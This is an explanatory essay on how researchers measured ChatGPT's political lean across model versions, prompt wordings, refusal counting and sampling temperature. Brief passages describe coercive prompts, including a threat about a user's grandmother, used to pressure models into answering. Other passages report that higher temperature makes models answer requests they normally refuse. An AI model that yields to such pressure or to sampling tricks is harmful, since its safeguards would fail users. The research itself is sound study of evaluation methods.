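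## Did later versions lean less to the left?

Chen and colleagues' survey does not settle whether later versions of ChatGPT were less left-leaning than the first ones. Several teams have tested this with political quizzes and mostly found the newer model closer to the centre, though every 2023 snapshot they tried on the Political Compass Test still scored on the libertarian left. Their main results look similar, but they made different comparisons. One team compared new API results with another researcher's website results, and another compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the same month. Only one compared earlier and later snapshots of the same model within 2023.

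### A March snapshot near the centre

The largest apparent move to the centre is in Fujimoto and Takemoto's *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT* (2023). On 13 May 2023 they used the API to give seven of the quizzes on Rozado's list to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the snapshot of 1 March. They told the model to select only one listed option, ran each quiz 20 times and kept the most frequent answer to each question. They excluded replies that picked no option, and when two options tied, they chose the stronger one. They skipped several of Rozado's other quizzes because the model gave invalid replies to most of the questions or the answer options were too complicated to tabulate.

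On the IDRLabs political coordinates test, the snapshot scored 2.8% right-wing and 11.1% liberal, whereas Rozado had found about 30% left-wing and 45% liberal. On the Political Spectrum Quiz, it scored 16.9% left-wing and 4.9% authoritarian, compared with Rozado's 75% left-wing and 30% libertarian. A right-wing score is unusual for ChatGPT, but 2.8% is probably the smallest distance from the exact centre that the coordinates test can record, since all the percentages Fujimoto and Takemoto give for that test are multiples of one thirty-sixth.

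They concluded that ChatGPT "no longer exhibits a clear left-libertarian orientation" and credited OpenAI's updates. The comparison can't support a claim that strong. They couldn't rerun the January version, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so they compared their own scores with Rozado's published ones. The two sets of scores came from different model versions, but also from different prompts, numbers of runs, rules for choosing an answer and means of access (API or website).

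Neutral answers explain much of the centrist score. When Fujimoto and Takemoto asked in English, the snapshot answered "neither agree nor disagree" to most of the coordinates questions, which counts for neither side. The Political Compass Test has no such option, and there the same snapshot scored 30.0% left and 48.2% libertarian. Fujimoto and Takemoto suspect that the Political Compass result is misleading, because people also tend to give more extreme answers when a questionnaire has no neutral option. They may be right, but it isn't clear that the model lost its lean, since it still leaned left when it couldn't choose a neutral answer.

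However, Rozado used the same coordinates test, presumably with the same neutral option. The January version must have given non-neutral answers to many questions that the March snapshot, as Fujimoto and Takemoto prompted it, answered "neutral". The difference could come from a change between the versions or from the different prompts.

The scoring rule, which counted only the most frequent valid answer to each question, probably also made the results somewhat more neutral. One question asked whether security leaks like Edward Snowden's do more harm than good. More than 8 of the 20 replies were invalid, and among the rest, neutral was only slightly more common than agreement or disagreement. The rule still scored the response to this question as neutral.

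The snapshot also scored near the centre in Japanese, but for a different reason. It took a side on most of the coordinates questions, yet scored only 11.1% left-wing and 8.3% liberal because its opposing answers largely cancelled out. It agreed that the government should provide free healthcare, but disagreed with capping the pay of bankers and chief executives and with taxing industry more to protect the climate. In English it was neutral on all three. A score near the centre can therefore come from a model that avoids the questions or from one that gives politically mixed answers.

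Fujimoto and Takemoto also told the model to answer from the standpoint of a person of a given sex or race. Most of these instructions changed the score only a little. But when they asked in Japanese and specified a Black person's standpoint, the supposedly rebalanced snapshot's score rose to 33.3% left-wing and 38.9% liberal, close to what Rozado had found in January for the version it replaced.

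### The same snapshot, back on the left

Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, ran the Political Compass Test 100 times each on gpt-4-0314 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the snapshot that Fujimoto and Takemoto had used. The GPT-3.5 snapshot averaged −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social one. Fujimoto and Takemoto's percentages for that snapshot correspond to −3.0 and −4.8 on the same scale.

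These are the main Political Compass scores for ChatGPT's models up to March 2023. The figures for the first three rows come from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*.

| Test | Model | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann and colleagues | Website, first or 15 December version | about −7 | about −5 |
| Rozado | Website, 9 January version | about −5 | about −5 |
| TU Dortmund's first test | Website, by April 2023 | about −6 | about −6 |
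| Fujimoto and Takemoto | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | −3.0 | −4.8 |
| Weber and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | −6.59 | −6.07 |
| Weber and colleagues | gpt-4-0314 | −5.40 | −4.73 |

The two results for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 differ by 3.6 points on the economic axis, although both teams gave the same quiz to the same snapshot. OpenAI promised not to change snapshots, so the gap almost certainly comes from how each team asked the questions and scored the answers, rather than from drift. The gap is also larger than any difference between versions that the table could show.

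Fujimoto and Takemoto's March score is two points closer to the economic centre than Rozado's January score, but Weber and colleagues' March score is about a point and a half further left. Because these comparisons point in opposite directions, neither is good evidence that the model changed. The claim that OpenAI's updates had removed the left-libertarian lean by March is wrong for this quiz. A weaker version of the claim might still hold for quizzes with a neutral option, if the March snapshot really was more likely than the January version to choose that option.

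Judging by the TU Dortmund row, the difference between the website and the API probably doesn't explain why Fujimoto and Takemoto's results differed from everyone else's. Rutinowski's group had typed those questions into the website by hand and repeated the test ten times, and their result was within about half a point of what they later got from the API.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same month

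Weber and colleagues tested both snapshots with the same test and method, which makes the gap between them much more trustworthy than a gap between two teams' results. GPT-4 scored 1.19 points closer to the centre on the economic axis and 1.34 points closer on the social axis. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. Even if single runs had a standard deviation of two points, a high guess given how steady the group's earlier runs were, each gap between the 100-run averages would be more than four standard errors.

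OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4, leaned less to the left, but this was a difference between two models, not drift in ChatGPT over the two weeks between their snapshots. OpenAI kept offering both models, so GPT-4's arrival changed nothing for people who stayed on the free website.

Refusals are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because GPT-4's March snapshot still answered opinion questions readily.

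### What milder answers do to a score

A Political Compass score depends partly on how strongly the test taker agrees or disagrees. The quiz's real weights are unpublished, so this example uses an invented scoring rule. Suppose a strong answer counts 2 and a mild one counts 1, and the score is the total for left-wing answers minus the total for right-wing answers. A model that gives eight left-wing and two right-wing answers scores 16 − 4 = 12 if all ten are strong, and 8 − 2 = 6 if all ten are mild. A model that switched from strong to mild answers would therefore move halfway to the centre without changing sides on any question.

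GPT-3.5 chose one of the "strongly" options in 31% of its answers and GPT-4 in only 3%. These shares cover all 500 runs that Weber and colleagues made with each model. In 400 of those runs, they had assigned the model a role, such as taking a liberal or conservative position, so the shares for the 100 runs without an assigned role may be different.

If they are about the same, we can estimate how much of the gap comes from milder answers. Under the invented rule, the average weight of an answer is 1.31 for GPT-3.5 and 1.03 for GPT-4. If GPT-4 had taken the same sides as GPT-3.5, with its strong answers spread evenly between left and right, its scores would be about 79% of GPT-3.5's, or −5.18 and −4.77. Its actual scores were −5.40 and −4.73, so milder answers could account for the whole difference between the two models.

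The close match is partly luck, because it depends on counting a strong answer twice as much as a mild one. If a strong answer counted one and a half times as much, the same calculation would still explain about two thirds of the economic gap and a little over half of the social gap. GPT-4 was probably less emphatic than GPT-3.5 and may also have taken slightly different positions. Less emphasis is a real difference, and readers may prefer it, but most people who hear that a chatbot has become "less left-wing" will assume that its positions have changed.

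A simple check is to merge "strongly agree" with "agree", do the same for disagreement, and compare the models again. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which tested language models on Swiss political questions, used a similar argument to rule out the answer scale as the cause of a reversal it had found. It notes that reducing four options to two lowers the overall level of agreement but cannot reverse the direction of a left-right pattern. In the toy example, softening all the answers equally can't move the score past the centre either, but softening them unevenly can. If six left-wing and four right-wing answers are all strong, the score is 12 − 8 = 4 to the left. If only the left-wing answers become mild, the score is 6 − 8 = −2, which is right of centre, even though six of the ten answers are still left-wing.

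Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, used another measure, which ignores how strongly a model agrees or disagrees. They sorted free-text replies into agreement, disagreement and neutrality, then subtracted the share of disagreement from the share of agreement, separately for left-wing and right-wing statements. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of social attitudes. They put each statement to the models in three versions, one of which reversed its political meaning, so a model that agreed with everything would score near zero. GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot scored close to the centre, and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a snapshot from January 2024, scored clearly on the left.

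So some difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 remains when strength doesn't count. But neutral replies pull this measure towards zero because they count in the total used to calculate the shares. Ten replies with six on the left, two on the right and two neutral give a net lean of 40%. With three on the left, one on the right and six neutral, the net lean is 20%, although left-wing replies outnumber right-wing ones three to one in both cases. GPT-4's June snapshot was reluctant to offer opinions, so its place near the centre may owe a lot to replies that took no side. The comparison is also awkward because the GPT-3.5 snapshot, which leans further left, is the later of the two.

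Faulborn and colleagues also found that the Political Compass Test makes GPT-3.5 look further left than the World Values Survey does, while GPT-4 scores about the same on both. If this was already true of the March snapshots, the choice of test would have widened the gap that Weber and colleagues measured.

One of their examples looks like a real change of position. In December 2022, ChatGPT told Rozado that people who refuse to work should still get benefits. The January 2024 snapshot agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who can work but refuse to "should not expect society's support". But it also agreed, on the World Values Survey, that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone. One pair of answers to different prompts is far too little to establish a trend. Showing that a later model had changed its positions would take many such comparisons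 of individual answers, which a total score doesn't provide.

### June against November 2023

*“Turning right”?* (Liu, Panwang and Gu, 2025) provides the best evidence of drift in political lean. It compared older and newer snapshots of the same models on the Political Compass Test. According to ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*, the older snapshots included gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, and the newer ones were the November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, at least, the comparison was therefore between versions of the same product about five months apart.

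The researchers ran more than 3,000 tests. According to Hedrih's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (2025), they left the randomness setting at its default, sent the prompts from three accounts, kept earlier answers from influencing later ones and controlled for language. The default setting is a sensible choice for a claim about ChatGPT because it is meant to match what ordinary users get.

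The researchers used bootstrapping to estimate how precise their averages were. This involves drawing thousands of random samples from the results already collected, allowing the same result to be picked more than once, and averaging each sample. The spread of these averages shows how much the original average could have varied by chance. If the spreads for an old and a new snapshot hardly overlap, run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

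The newer snapshots scored further right, though every version remained in the libertarian-left quadrant. Liu and colleagues judged the shift statistically significant. It appeared on both axes and was larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*.

With so many tests, a shift can be statistically significant and still be very small. If each snapshot had been tested 1,000 times and single scores had a standard deviation of one point, a difference of a tenth of a point on this 20-point scale would be significant. News coverage repeated the word "significant" without giving the size in points, although ZME Science called the shift "marginal". A marginal shift could also come from a few answers changing from "strongly agree" to "agree", and bootstrapping can't rule this out because it resamples total scores or answers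 and doesn't show why they differ.

The result is less reliable for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's November snapshot almost never picked an option in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, so its score depends on the prompt the researchers used to get an answer, and that prompt may also affect which side it takes. Both GPT-3.5 snapshots answered far more readily.

The shift could mean that OpenAI made its models a little more even-handed, or that the models changed position on particular issues. Total scores can't distinguish between the two.

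### Three claims in one headline

"Closer to the centre", "further right than before" and "right of centre" are different claims. A model that moves from −6 to −5 on the economic axis is further right than before and closer to the centre, but still well to the left. One that moves from +2 to +4 is also further right than before, but it is further from the centre. A model is right of centre only if it scores above zero, and no ChatGPT snapshot from 2023 did so on the Political Compass Test in any of these retests.

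News reports on Liu and colleagues' paper usually mentioned, correctly, that ChatGPT still leaned left after its shift to the right. Gizmodo described its views as "shifting right" in a headline, but added in the line beneath that the chatbot still seemed to lean left. Desmarais, in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*, explained that the "libertarian left" values remained. ZME Science was less careful when it wrote that the answers were inching closer to "centre-right positions". This is true of any left-wing score that moves right, but it suggests that ChatGPT was on its way to the centre-right, which the results don't support.

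"Right" is also a confusing word for the social axis, where a shift towards the centre means that the answers became less libertarian, not that they favoured free markets more.

The paper's timing caused another misunderstanding. It appeared in early 2025, when technology companies were courting Donald Trump's new administration, and Gizmodo warned readers against connecting the two. The changes it measured could not have been a response to Trump's election win, because OpenAI released the newest snapshot in November 2023, a year before the election.

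### GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and after

Weber's group has since extended its comparison to GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) found across 4,000 generated answers that newer models "appear less left-leaning", though their answers to a personality test still fitted a progressive profile. The total would match 100 runs for each combination of four models, five role settings and two questionnaires. If so, each model's ordinary Political Compass score is again based on 100 runs.

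Summaries of the paper differ slightly in how broadly they state the trend. Statistics Views' *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* describes newer versions as less strongly aligned with left-leaning positions. RC Trust's *Tracking AI bias as language models evolve* (2026), from the research centre where some of the team work, limits this to "some newer versions" and calls them only "somewhat" less aligned. The cautious wording is safer because four models are few to base a trend on, and "less strongly aligned" could again mean milder answers.

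Nogueira and colleagues (2026) found something similar in more recent chatbots. In *Changing Tunes*, they asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions based on real regulatory changes every week for 36 weeks. The answers were mostly neutral and drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also became more hedged, so it is hard to say how much of the drift was a change of position and how much was a loss of confidence.

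OpenAI's new models have not always been closer to the centre than the ones before them. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a public tracker that repeatedly gives a political compass quiz to models from many companies. GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of these models on both axes, while the older GPT-4o was among the most moderate.

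## How far did the wording of the test decide the result?

*More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) reported a "significant and systematic political bias" in ChatGPT towards the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in Britain. It came out on 17 August and got wide press coverage. Critics soon showed that ChatGPT mostly refused to answer when the same statements were put to it differently, and that swapping the order of two party names seemed to change which party it agreed with.

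### A Democrat and a Republican in the prompt

Motoki and colleagues used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and put many of them into a single prompt. For each statement, the model had to give its own answer, then an average Democrat's, then an average Republican's. They allowed only the test's four options and told the model not to explain its answers. They ran the test 100 times in shuffled order, scored each answer from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree"), and averaged the scores for each statement.

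They then calculated the correlation between the model's own 62 averages and those of each imitation partisan. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposed. The model's own answers had a correlation of 0.957 with the imitation Democrat's and −0.118, statistically indistinguishable from zero, with the imitation Republican's. The correlation was 0.97 with an imitation Lula supporter in Brazil and 0.98 with an imitation Labour supporter in Britain.

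As a check, Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT write politically neutral statements, such as one about whether people prefer buying a house to renting. When ChatGPT responded to these while imitating a partisan of either side, its answers closely matched the ones it gave as itself, as they expected.

The 100 runs are a big improvement on Rozado's hand-typed quizzes, and the comparison doesn't depend on where the quiz puts its centre. But a chatbot that is bad at imitating partisans will look biased even if it isn't, as Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT* (2023).

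The paper's online appendix, *ChatGPT answers*, suggests that he was right to worry. On the statement "The rich are too highly taxed", the imitation Democrat averaged 1.50 and the imitation Republican 1.06, so the Republican agreed less. The Brazilian pair also scored in the opposite order to the one expected, with 1.27 for the Lula supporter and 0.55 for the supporter of Jair Bolsonaro, his right-wing rival. Only the British pair scored in the expected order.

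### What the critics found

This much-discussed paper tested an older model instead of ChatGPT, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in AI Snake Oil. The researchers named the model, text-davinci-003, in the appendix and justified the choice on the grounds that it and ChatGPT both belong to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. They may not have had a better option. OpenAI opened the API to its chat models only on 1 March 2023, and they submitted the paper on 17 March, so they probably couldn't have used a script to query ChatGPT's own model when they collected most of their answers. Still, the title should have named the model they tested.

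Narayanan and Kapoor then put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT and asked for its opinion, without listing any options.

| Reply to an open question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 52 | 33 |
| Said it had no opinions, then gave a view | 5 | 5 |
| Answered directly | 5 | 24 |

The broad definition of refusal included replies that gave someone else's view, such as that of economists. Those replies can still lean to one side.

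When required to choose from a list, both models answered directly about 80% of the time. GPT-4 had answered only 8% of the same statements directly without that requirement, and it was not updated in between. The difference of about 72 percentage points is nearly as large as the fall in GPT-4's response rate between its March and June snapshots, which suggests that the prompt can strongly affect whether the model answers.

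Text-davinci-003 never refused. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that OpenAI trained its models to comply when a prompt demands a strict output format, because such prompts usually come from software that would break if it got an explanation instead. That seems plausible, though they didn't test it.

Colin Fraser tried the prompt on ChatGPT and found a different problem. Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs* quotes him as finding that, 81% of the time, ChatGPT agreed with whichever party the prompt named first. Motoki and colleagues had shuffled the statements, but the prompt in their appendix names the Democrat first. Their check with neutral statements could not have caught this, because Democrats and Republicans answer such statements alike, so the model's answers would match both parties whichever came first. AI Snake Oil adds that Fraser found strong evidence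 that the model lost track of a long list and gave every statement the same answer.

Fraser's result makes the 0.957 almost useless as a measure of party preference, but it doesn't show that text-davinci-003 had no lean. The model wrote its own choice before the Democrat's, so it may have copied its own answer into the next column. In that case, changing the order of the parties would change the imitations but not the model's own answers. Those answers can be judged without the imitations. On a scale where 1 means "disagree" and 2 means "agree", the model averaged 0.77 on keeping the death penalty as an option, 0.63 on always banning abortion when the woman's life isn't at risk, and 1.95 on letting same-sex couples adopt. These are left-wing or libertarian answers by most people's standards.

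Even the model's own answers depended on the rest of the prompt. Its average answer to "The freer the market, the freer the people" was 1.62 in the American runs, 1.58 in the Brazilian ones and 1.10 in the British ones. The American average was closer to agreeing and the British one closer to disagreeing, and the gap between them is more than eight standard errors. The most likely cause is the change of party names. Motoki and colleagues noticed that these averages differed between sets of runs, called the differences slight, and took them as a further reason for bootstrapping. But bootstrapping can't detect a prompt effect that is present in all 100 runs.

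Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that ChatGPT may well express liberal views to its users, but that this paper is little evidence of it. Some of the press went further. The headline of midian182's TechSpot report, *Study reveals left-wing bias in ChatGPT's responses* (2023), later gained the words "Correction: it doesn't". But nobody had shown that ChatGPT's responses had no left-wing bias. We can't tell from GPT-4's 84% refusal rate which way its other answers leaned, and most people were using GPT-3.5, which had refused only about half the statements.

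*Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) addresses two of the objections, though it extends the method more than it replies to these critics. It compared GPT-4's answers with those of real people who had taken a Pew survey, which removed the need for simulated partisans. When asked to play an average American on 19 questions, GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot gave answers that matched those of left-wing Americans more closely than real average Americans' answers did. But because the model was still playing a part, the result shows how GPT-4 portrays Americans and is weak evidence of how it answers when it isn't playing anyone.

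The researchers also had GPT-4 write paragraphs on political themes, to address the objection that nobody gives chatbots questionnaires. Its ordinary text was closer to its left-wing version on most themes, but closer to its right-wing version on others, such as American military supremacy.

### Eighty per cent or twenty-two?

Narayanan and Kapoor's 80% figure is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' survey, in which GPT-4's June snapshot answered only 22.1% of the questions. Both tests were multiple choice and told the model to choose an answer. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* provides a useful third case.

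| | AI Snake Oil | Chen and colleagues | *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of test | August 2023 | Summer 2023 | January 2024 |
| Access | ChatGPT, by hand | API | API |
| GPT-4 version | Whatever ChatGPT ran that month | June snapshot | June and November snapshots |
| Questions | 62 quiz statements | 1,506 survey questions | 62 quiz statements |
| Temperature | ChatGPT's own setting | 0.1 | 0 |
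| GPT-4 answered | About 80% | 22.1% | Few or none |
| GPT-3.5 answered | About 80% | 96.7% | At least 80.6% |

The choice of questions can't be the main reason for the gap in answer rates. Two of the teams gave GPT-4 the same 62 statements, and it answered about 80% of them in one test and almost none in the other. Through the API, the June snapshot also declined most of both the survey questions and the quiz statements. So the high answer rate from ChatGPT is the result that needs explaining.

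ChatGPT may have run a different model that August, or had background instructions that made it more willing to choose. Narayanan and Kapoor may also have found a more effective wording. Someone would have had to send the same prompt to both the website and the API on the same day to separate these explanations, and OpenAI has since replaced the website's model. GPT-3.5's results don't help separate them because it answered readily in all three tests.

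None of this undermines the fall that Chen and colleagues measured, because they gave both snapshots the same prompt. But 22.1% is a poor estimate of how often a ChatGPT Plus subscriber would have got an answer that summer.

### What refusals do to a lean score

How a team counts refusals can affect the measured lean more than the answers do. Suppose a model answers 100 political questions, 60 on the left and 40 on the right. Its net lean, the left share minus the right share, is 20 points to the left. A new version then answers only 22 of the 100 in the same proportion, which gives an average of 13.2 answers on the left and 8.8 on the right. Its net lean is still 20 points if the team excludes refusals, but 4.4 points if the team counts them as neutral answers.

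Counting refusals as zero gives a net lean of (13.2 − 8.8) ÷ 100, or 4.4 points, even though the remaining answers have not changed. Dropping the refusals and dividing by 22 still gives a net lean of 20 points.

Dropping the refusals therefore looks like the better method, but it only works if the model declines left-leaning and right-leaning answers at the same rate. Suppose 10 of the 22 remaining answers are on the left and 12 are on the right.

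| Answers given | Refusals count as zero | Refusals dropped | Refusals pressed, original answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 left, 40 right | 20 left | 20 left | 20 left |
| 13.2 left, 8.8 right | 4.4 left | 20 left | 20 left |
| 10 left, 12 right | 2 right | 9.1 right | 20 left |

In the last row the model appears to have moved to the right, and dropping the refusals exaggerates this false shift. With a 60–40 split toward the left, the measured lean flips to the right whenever the model gives its left-leaning answers less than two thirds as often as its right-leaning ones. A model that starts further left, at 80–20, would have to give its left-leaning answers less than a quarter as often.

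Pressing the model for an answer avoids the problem only if it would have given the same answers freely. If the 78 forced answers in the middle row split evenly instead, the totals are 52.2 on the left and 47.8 on the right, and the net lean returns to 4.4 points.

Refusals can be lopsided. In their 2025 paper, Motoki and colleagues asked GPT-4 for images of political themes from different points of view, and it refused some of the right-wing ones but none of the left-wing ones. A similar pattern in a quiz would leave too few right-wing answers and make the model look further left than it is. But refusing to draw a picture is different from refusing to give an opinion. GPT-4's March snapshot answered nearly all the survey questions later put to the June snapshot, so one could check more directly whether it had given left-wing answers to the questions the June snapshot declined.

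The Political Compass Test has an extra trap. Its makers don't publish their scoring, but the appendix to Motoki and colleagues' paper lists a weight for every answer. "Agree" has a weight of zero on all 62 statements, and a constant added at the end shifts the total into place. So a researcher who uses these weights and enters a refusal as zero has in effect entered "agree". A model that refused everything would score 0.38 on the economic axis and 2.41 on the social one, which is right-wing and authoritarian. The quiz's website prevents this by insisting on an answer, but teams that calculate the scores themselves have to watch for it. (By the same weights, a strong answer usually counts a little under twice as much as a mild one, close to the rule assumed in the earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

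### Forced answers against open ones

The most systematic test of the wording is *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues. They first reviewed the twelve earlier papers that had given the Political Compass Test to a language model. Ten had used prompts meant to force a choice, and only three had tried any variation beyond repeating the same prompt.

Röttger and colleagues then made their own prompts increasingly insistent. The mildest asked for only the label of an option, while the strongest told the model that if it didn't pick one, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 resisted every version, but GPT-3.5's June snapshot gave more valid answers as the pressure increased. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model picks a side only under pressure, its choice is weak evidence of its political values. Comparing two versions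 under one prompt is still reasonable if the pressure affects both about equally, but it clearly affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differently.

Small changes in wording also affected the result. The researchers wrote ten versions of the opening question with the same meaning and tried them on GPT-3.5's November snapshot. When they asked how it "perceives" each statement, it scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one. When they told it to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. Both results are in the libertarian-left quadrant, but they are further apart than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were in Weber and colleagues' comparison. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under at least one wording and disagreed under another.

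For the open test, the researchers asked the model to write a blog post, an opinion piece or something similar about each statement. GPT-4 then labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels for GPT-3.5 matched those of human readers on all 100 texts checked. The prompts still required a clear stance, so the test is less open than Narayanan and Kapoor's plain request for an opinion. The researchers did not test GPT-4 itself, because they chose the two models that gave the most valid answers.

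GPT-3.5 switched position on 19 of the 62 statements, each time from mostly agreeing when it chose from a list to mostly disagreeing when it wrote freely. Röttger and colleagues report that its free answers were generally further right on economics and more libertarian on social questions. Their percentages work out to 4 of the 6 economic changes and 11 of the 13 social ones.

It is doubtful whether this was a political shift at all. By the weights in Motoki and colleagues' appendix, 43 statements count towards the social score, and disagreeing with 31 of them moves it in the libertarian direction. Answering "disagree" to the whole quiz would give a social score of −2.41, and answering "agree" throughout would give +2.41. If GPT-3.5 had simply become more inclined to disagree, whatever the statement, about 9 of the 13 social changes would have been in the libertarian direction. The economic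 statements are evenly balanced, so one would expect 3 of 6 there. The actual counts are only slightly higher.

The same habit may have affected Hartmann and colleagues' early result, which also came from a forced choice. When they reversed the meaning of the statements, ChatGPT's answers stayed on the libertarian left but, as *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* notes, were much nearer the centre. So the forced format probably exaggerated the lean without creating it. Even Rozado, whose quizzes began this line of research, has since written that forced choices don't reflect how people normally use these systems.

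### A different questionnaire

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre in August 2023 that the Political Compass Test is a popular online questionnaire, not a validated research tool. Faulborn and colleagues later made the same complaint in more detail. The test's makers have published little about how they wrote or tested the statements, some of which are loaded and some irrelevant, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things". Irrelevant statements still affect the score. By the weights above, a model that disagrees with the astrology statement scores about a quarter of a point more libertarian than one that agrees.

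Besides adding statements from the World Values Survey, the researchers deliberately varied the prompt. They used ten openings, including one with no introduction at all and one that said the user would be "really happy" to have the model's opinion. Combining these with three versions of each statement gave 30 prompts per statement, and they ran each one three times.

GPT-3.5's score changed more with the prompt's opening than that of any other chat-trained model tested, but no opening moved any of these models to the right of centre. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 caused much larger shifts than rewording an open question did, and the shifts followed no consistent pattern. The size and direction of the error depend on the model, so a single correction factor for forced-choice results wouldn't work.

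Open answers create another problem because someone has to decide what each one means. Faulborn and colleagues trained a program to label the replies and discarded any label with less than 90% confidence, which removed about a third of the data. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised another paper for a similar filter because it might have thrown out the refusals. Faulborn and colleagues reduced that risk by including a "neutral" label, but hedged replies are probably still harder to label with confidence than plain agreement, and so more likely to have been discarded.

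The quiz and the survey ranked the eleven models similarly but not identically, with a rank correlation of 0.71 on economic questions and 0.60 on cultural ones, where 1 would mean the same order. This partial agreement is a reason not to dismiss the earlier research.

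## What can one answer or one screenshot prove?

The quizzes and surveys asked ChatGPT dozens or hundreds of questions, but much of the public argument about its politics in early 2023 was about single replies that users posted as screenshots. The most famous example showed ChatGPT refusing to write a poem praising Donald Trump and then writing one for Joe Biden. An authentic screenshot proves that ChatGPT gave that reply at least once. It is much weaker evidence of what ChatGPT usually did, because ChatGPT generates its words partly at random and users choose which replies to post.

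### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The model then scores every token again, taking the new one into account.

The conversion uses a formula called softmax, which Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, write as

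$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{y_j/T}}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $y_i$ is its score, $N$ is the number of tokens and $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the top token wins more often. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Close to 0, nearly all the probability goes to the top token, and at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely.

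Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a political poem and only two opening words are likely. "Sure" has a score of 2.85, and "As", the start of "As an AI language model", scores 2.00.

| Temperature | "Sure" | "As" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

The model is the same in every row. A user would get the "As" opening about three times in ten at a temperature of 1, and about once in 5,000 tries at 0.1.

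A low temperature can also make an update look bigger than it would to ordinary users. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model starts 60% of its replies with "Sure" and the rest with one other word, and an update lowers the share for "Sure" to 40%. At 0.1, the same update would lower it from 98% to 2%. Chen and colleagues tested at 0.1, so if the ChatGPT website ran at a higher temperature, its visitors may have seen a smaller fall in GPT-4's response rate. This argument is rough because it assumes that one word decides the whole reply.

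A single opening word often comes close to deciding whether a model refuses. The model continues the text already there, and a refusal is the natural continuation of "As an AI language model, I". *SDialog* (2025) measured how concentrated such openings are in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. On harmful requests, "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first word, since most of the model's refusals start with it. On harmless requests, the most likely first word, "Here", averaged only 0.26. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, note that the first few tokens are typically enough to tell whether a model is refusing. They also found that a higher temperature makes a model more likely to answer some prompts it would normally refuse.

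*Refusal Tokens* (2024) turned this into a training method. Its models learned to begin every reply with a marker for either refusing or responding, which made the matching kind of reply highly likely, though not certain. ChatGPT's opening words didn't always determine the rest of its reply either, since it sometimes disclaimed an answer and then gave it anyway. Still, most of the random word choices in a reply change only its phrasing, while one in the first few words can decide whether the user gets a poem or a refusal.

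Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Another model labelled each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model tested, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four, a single reply at a temperature of 1 matched the verdict from many replies 90.3% of the time. Some of the disagreement arises because the judging model can label similar replies differently.

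Among Larsen's prompts, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same label, but none of the self-harm requests were. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm and much less on copyright. A request for a poem praising a politician is probably more like the copyright requests, since OpenAI wanted ChatGPT both to write poems and to stay out of politics.

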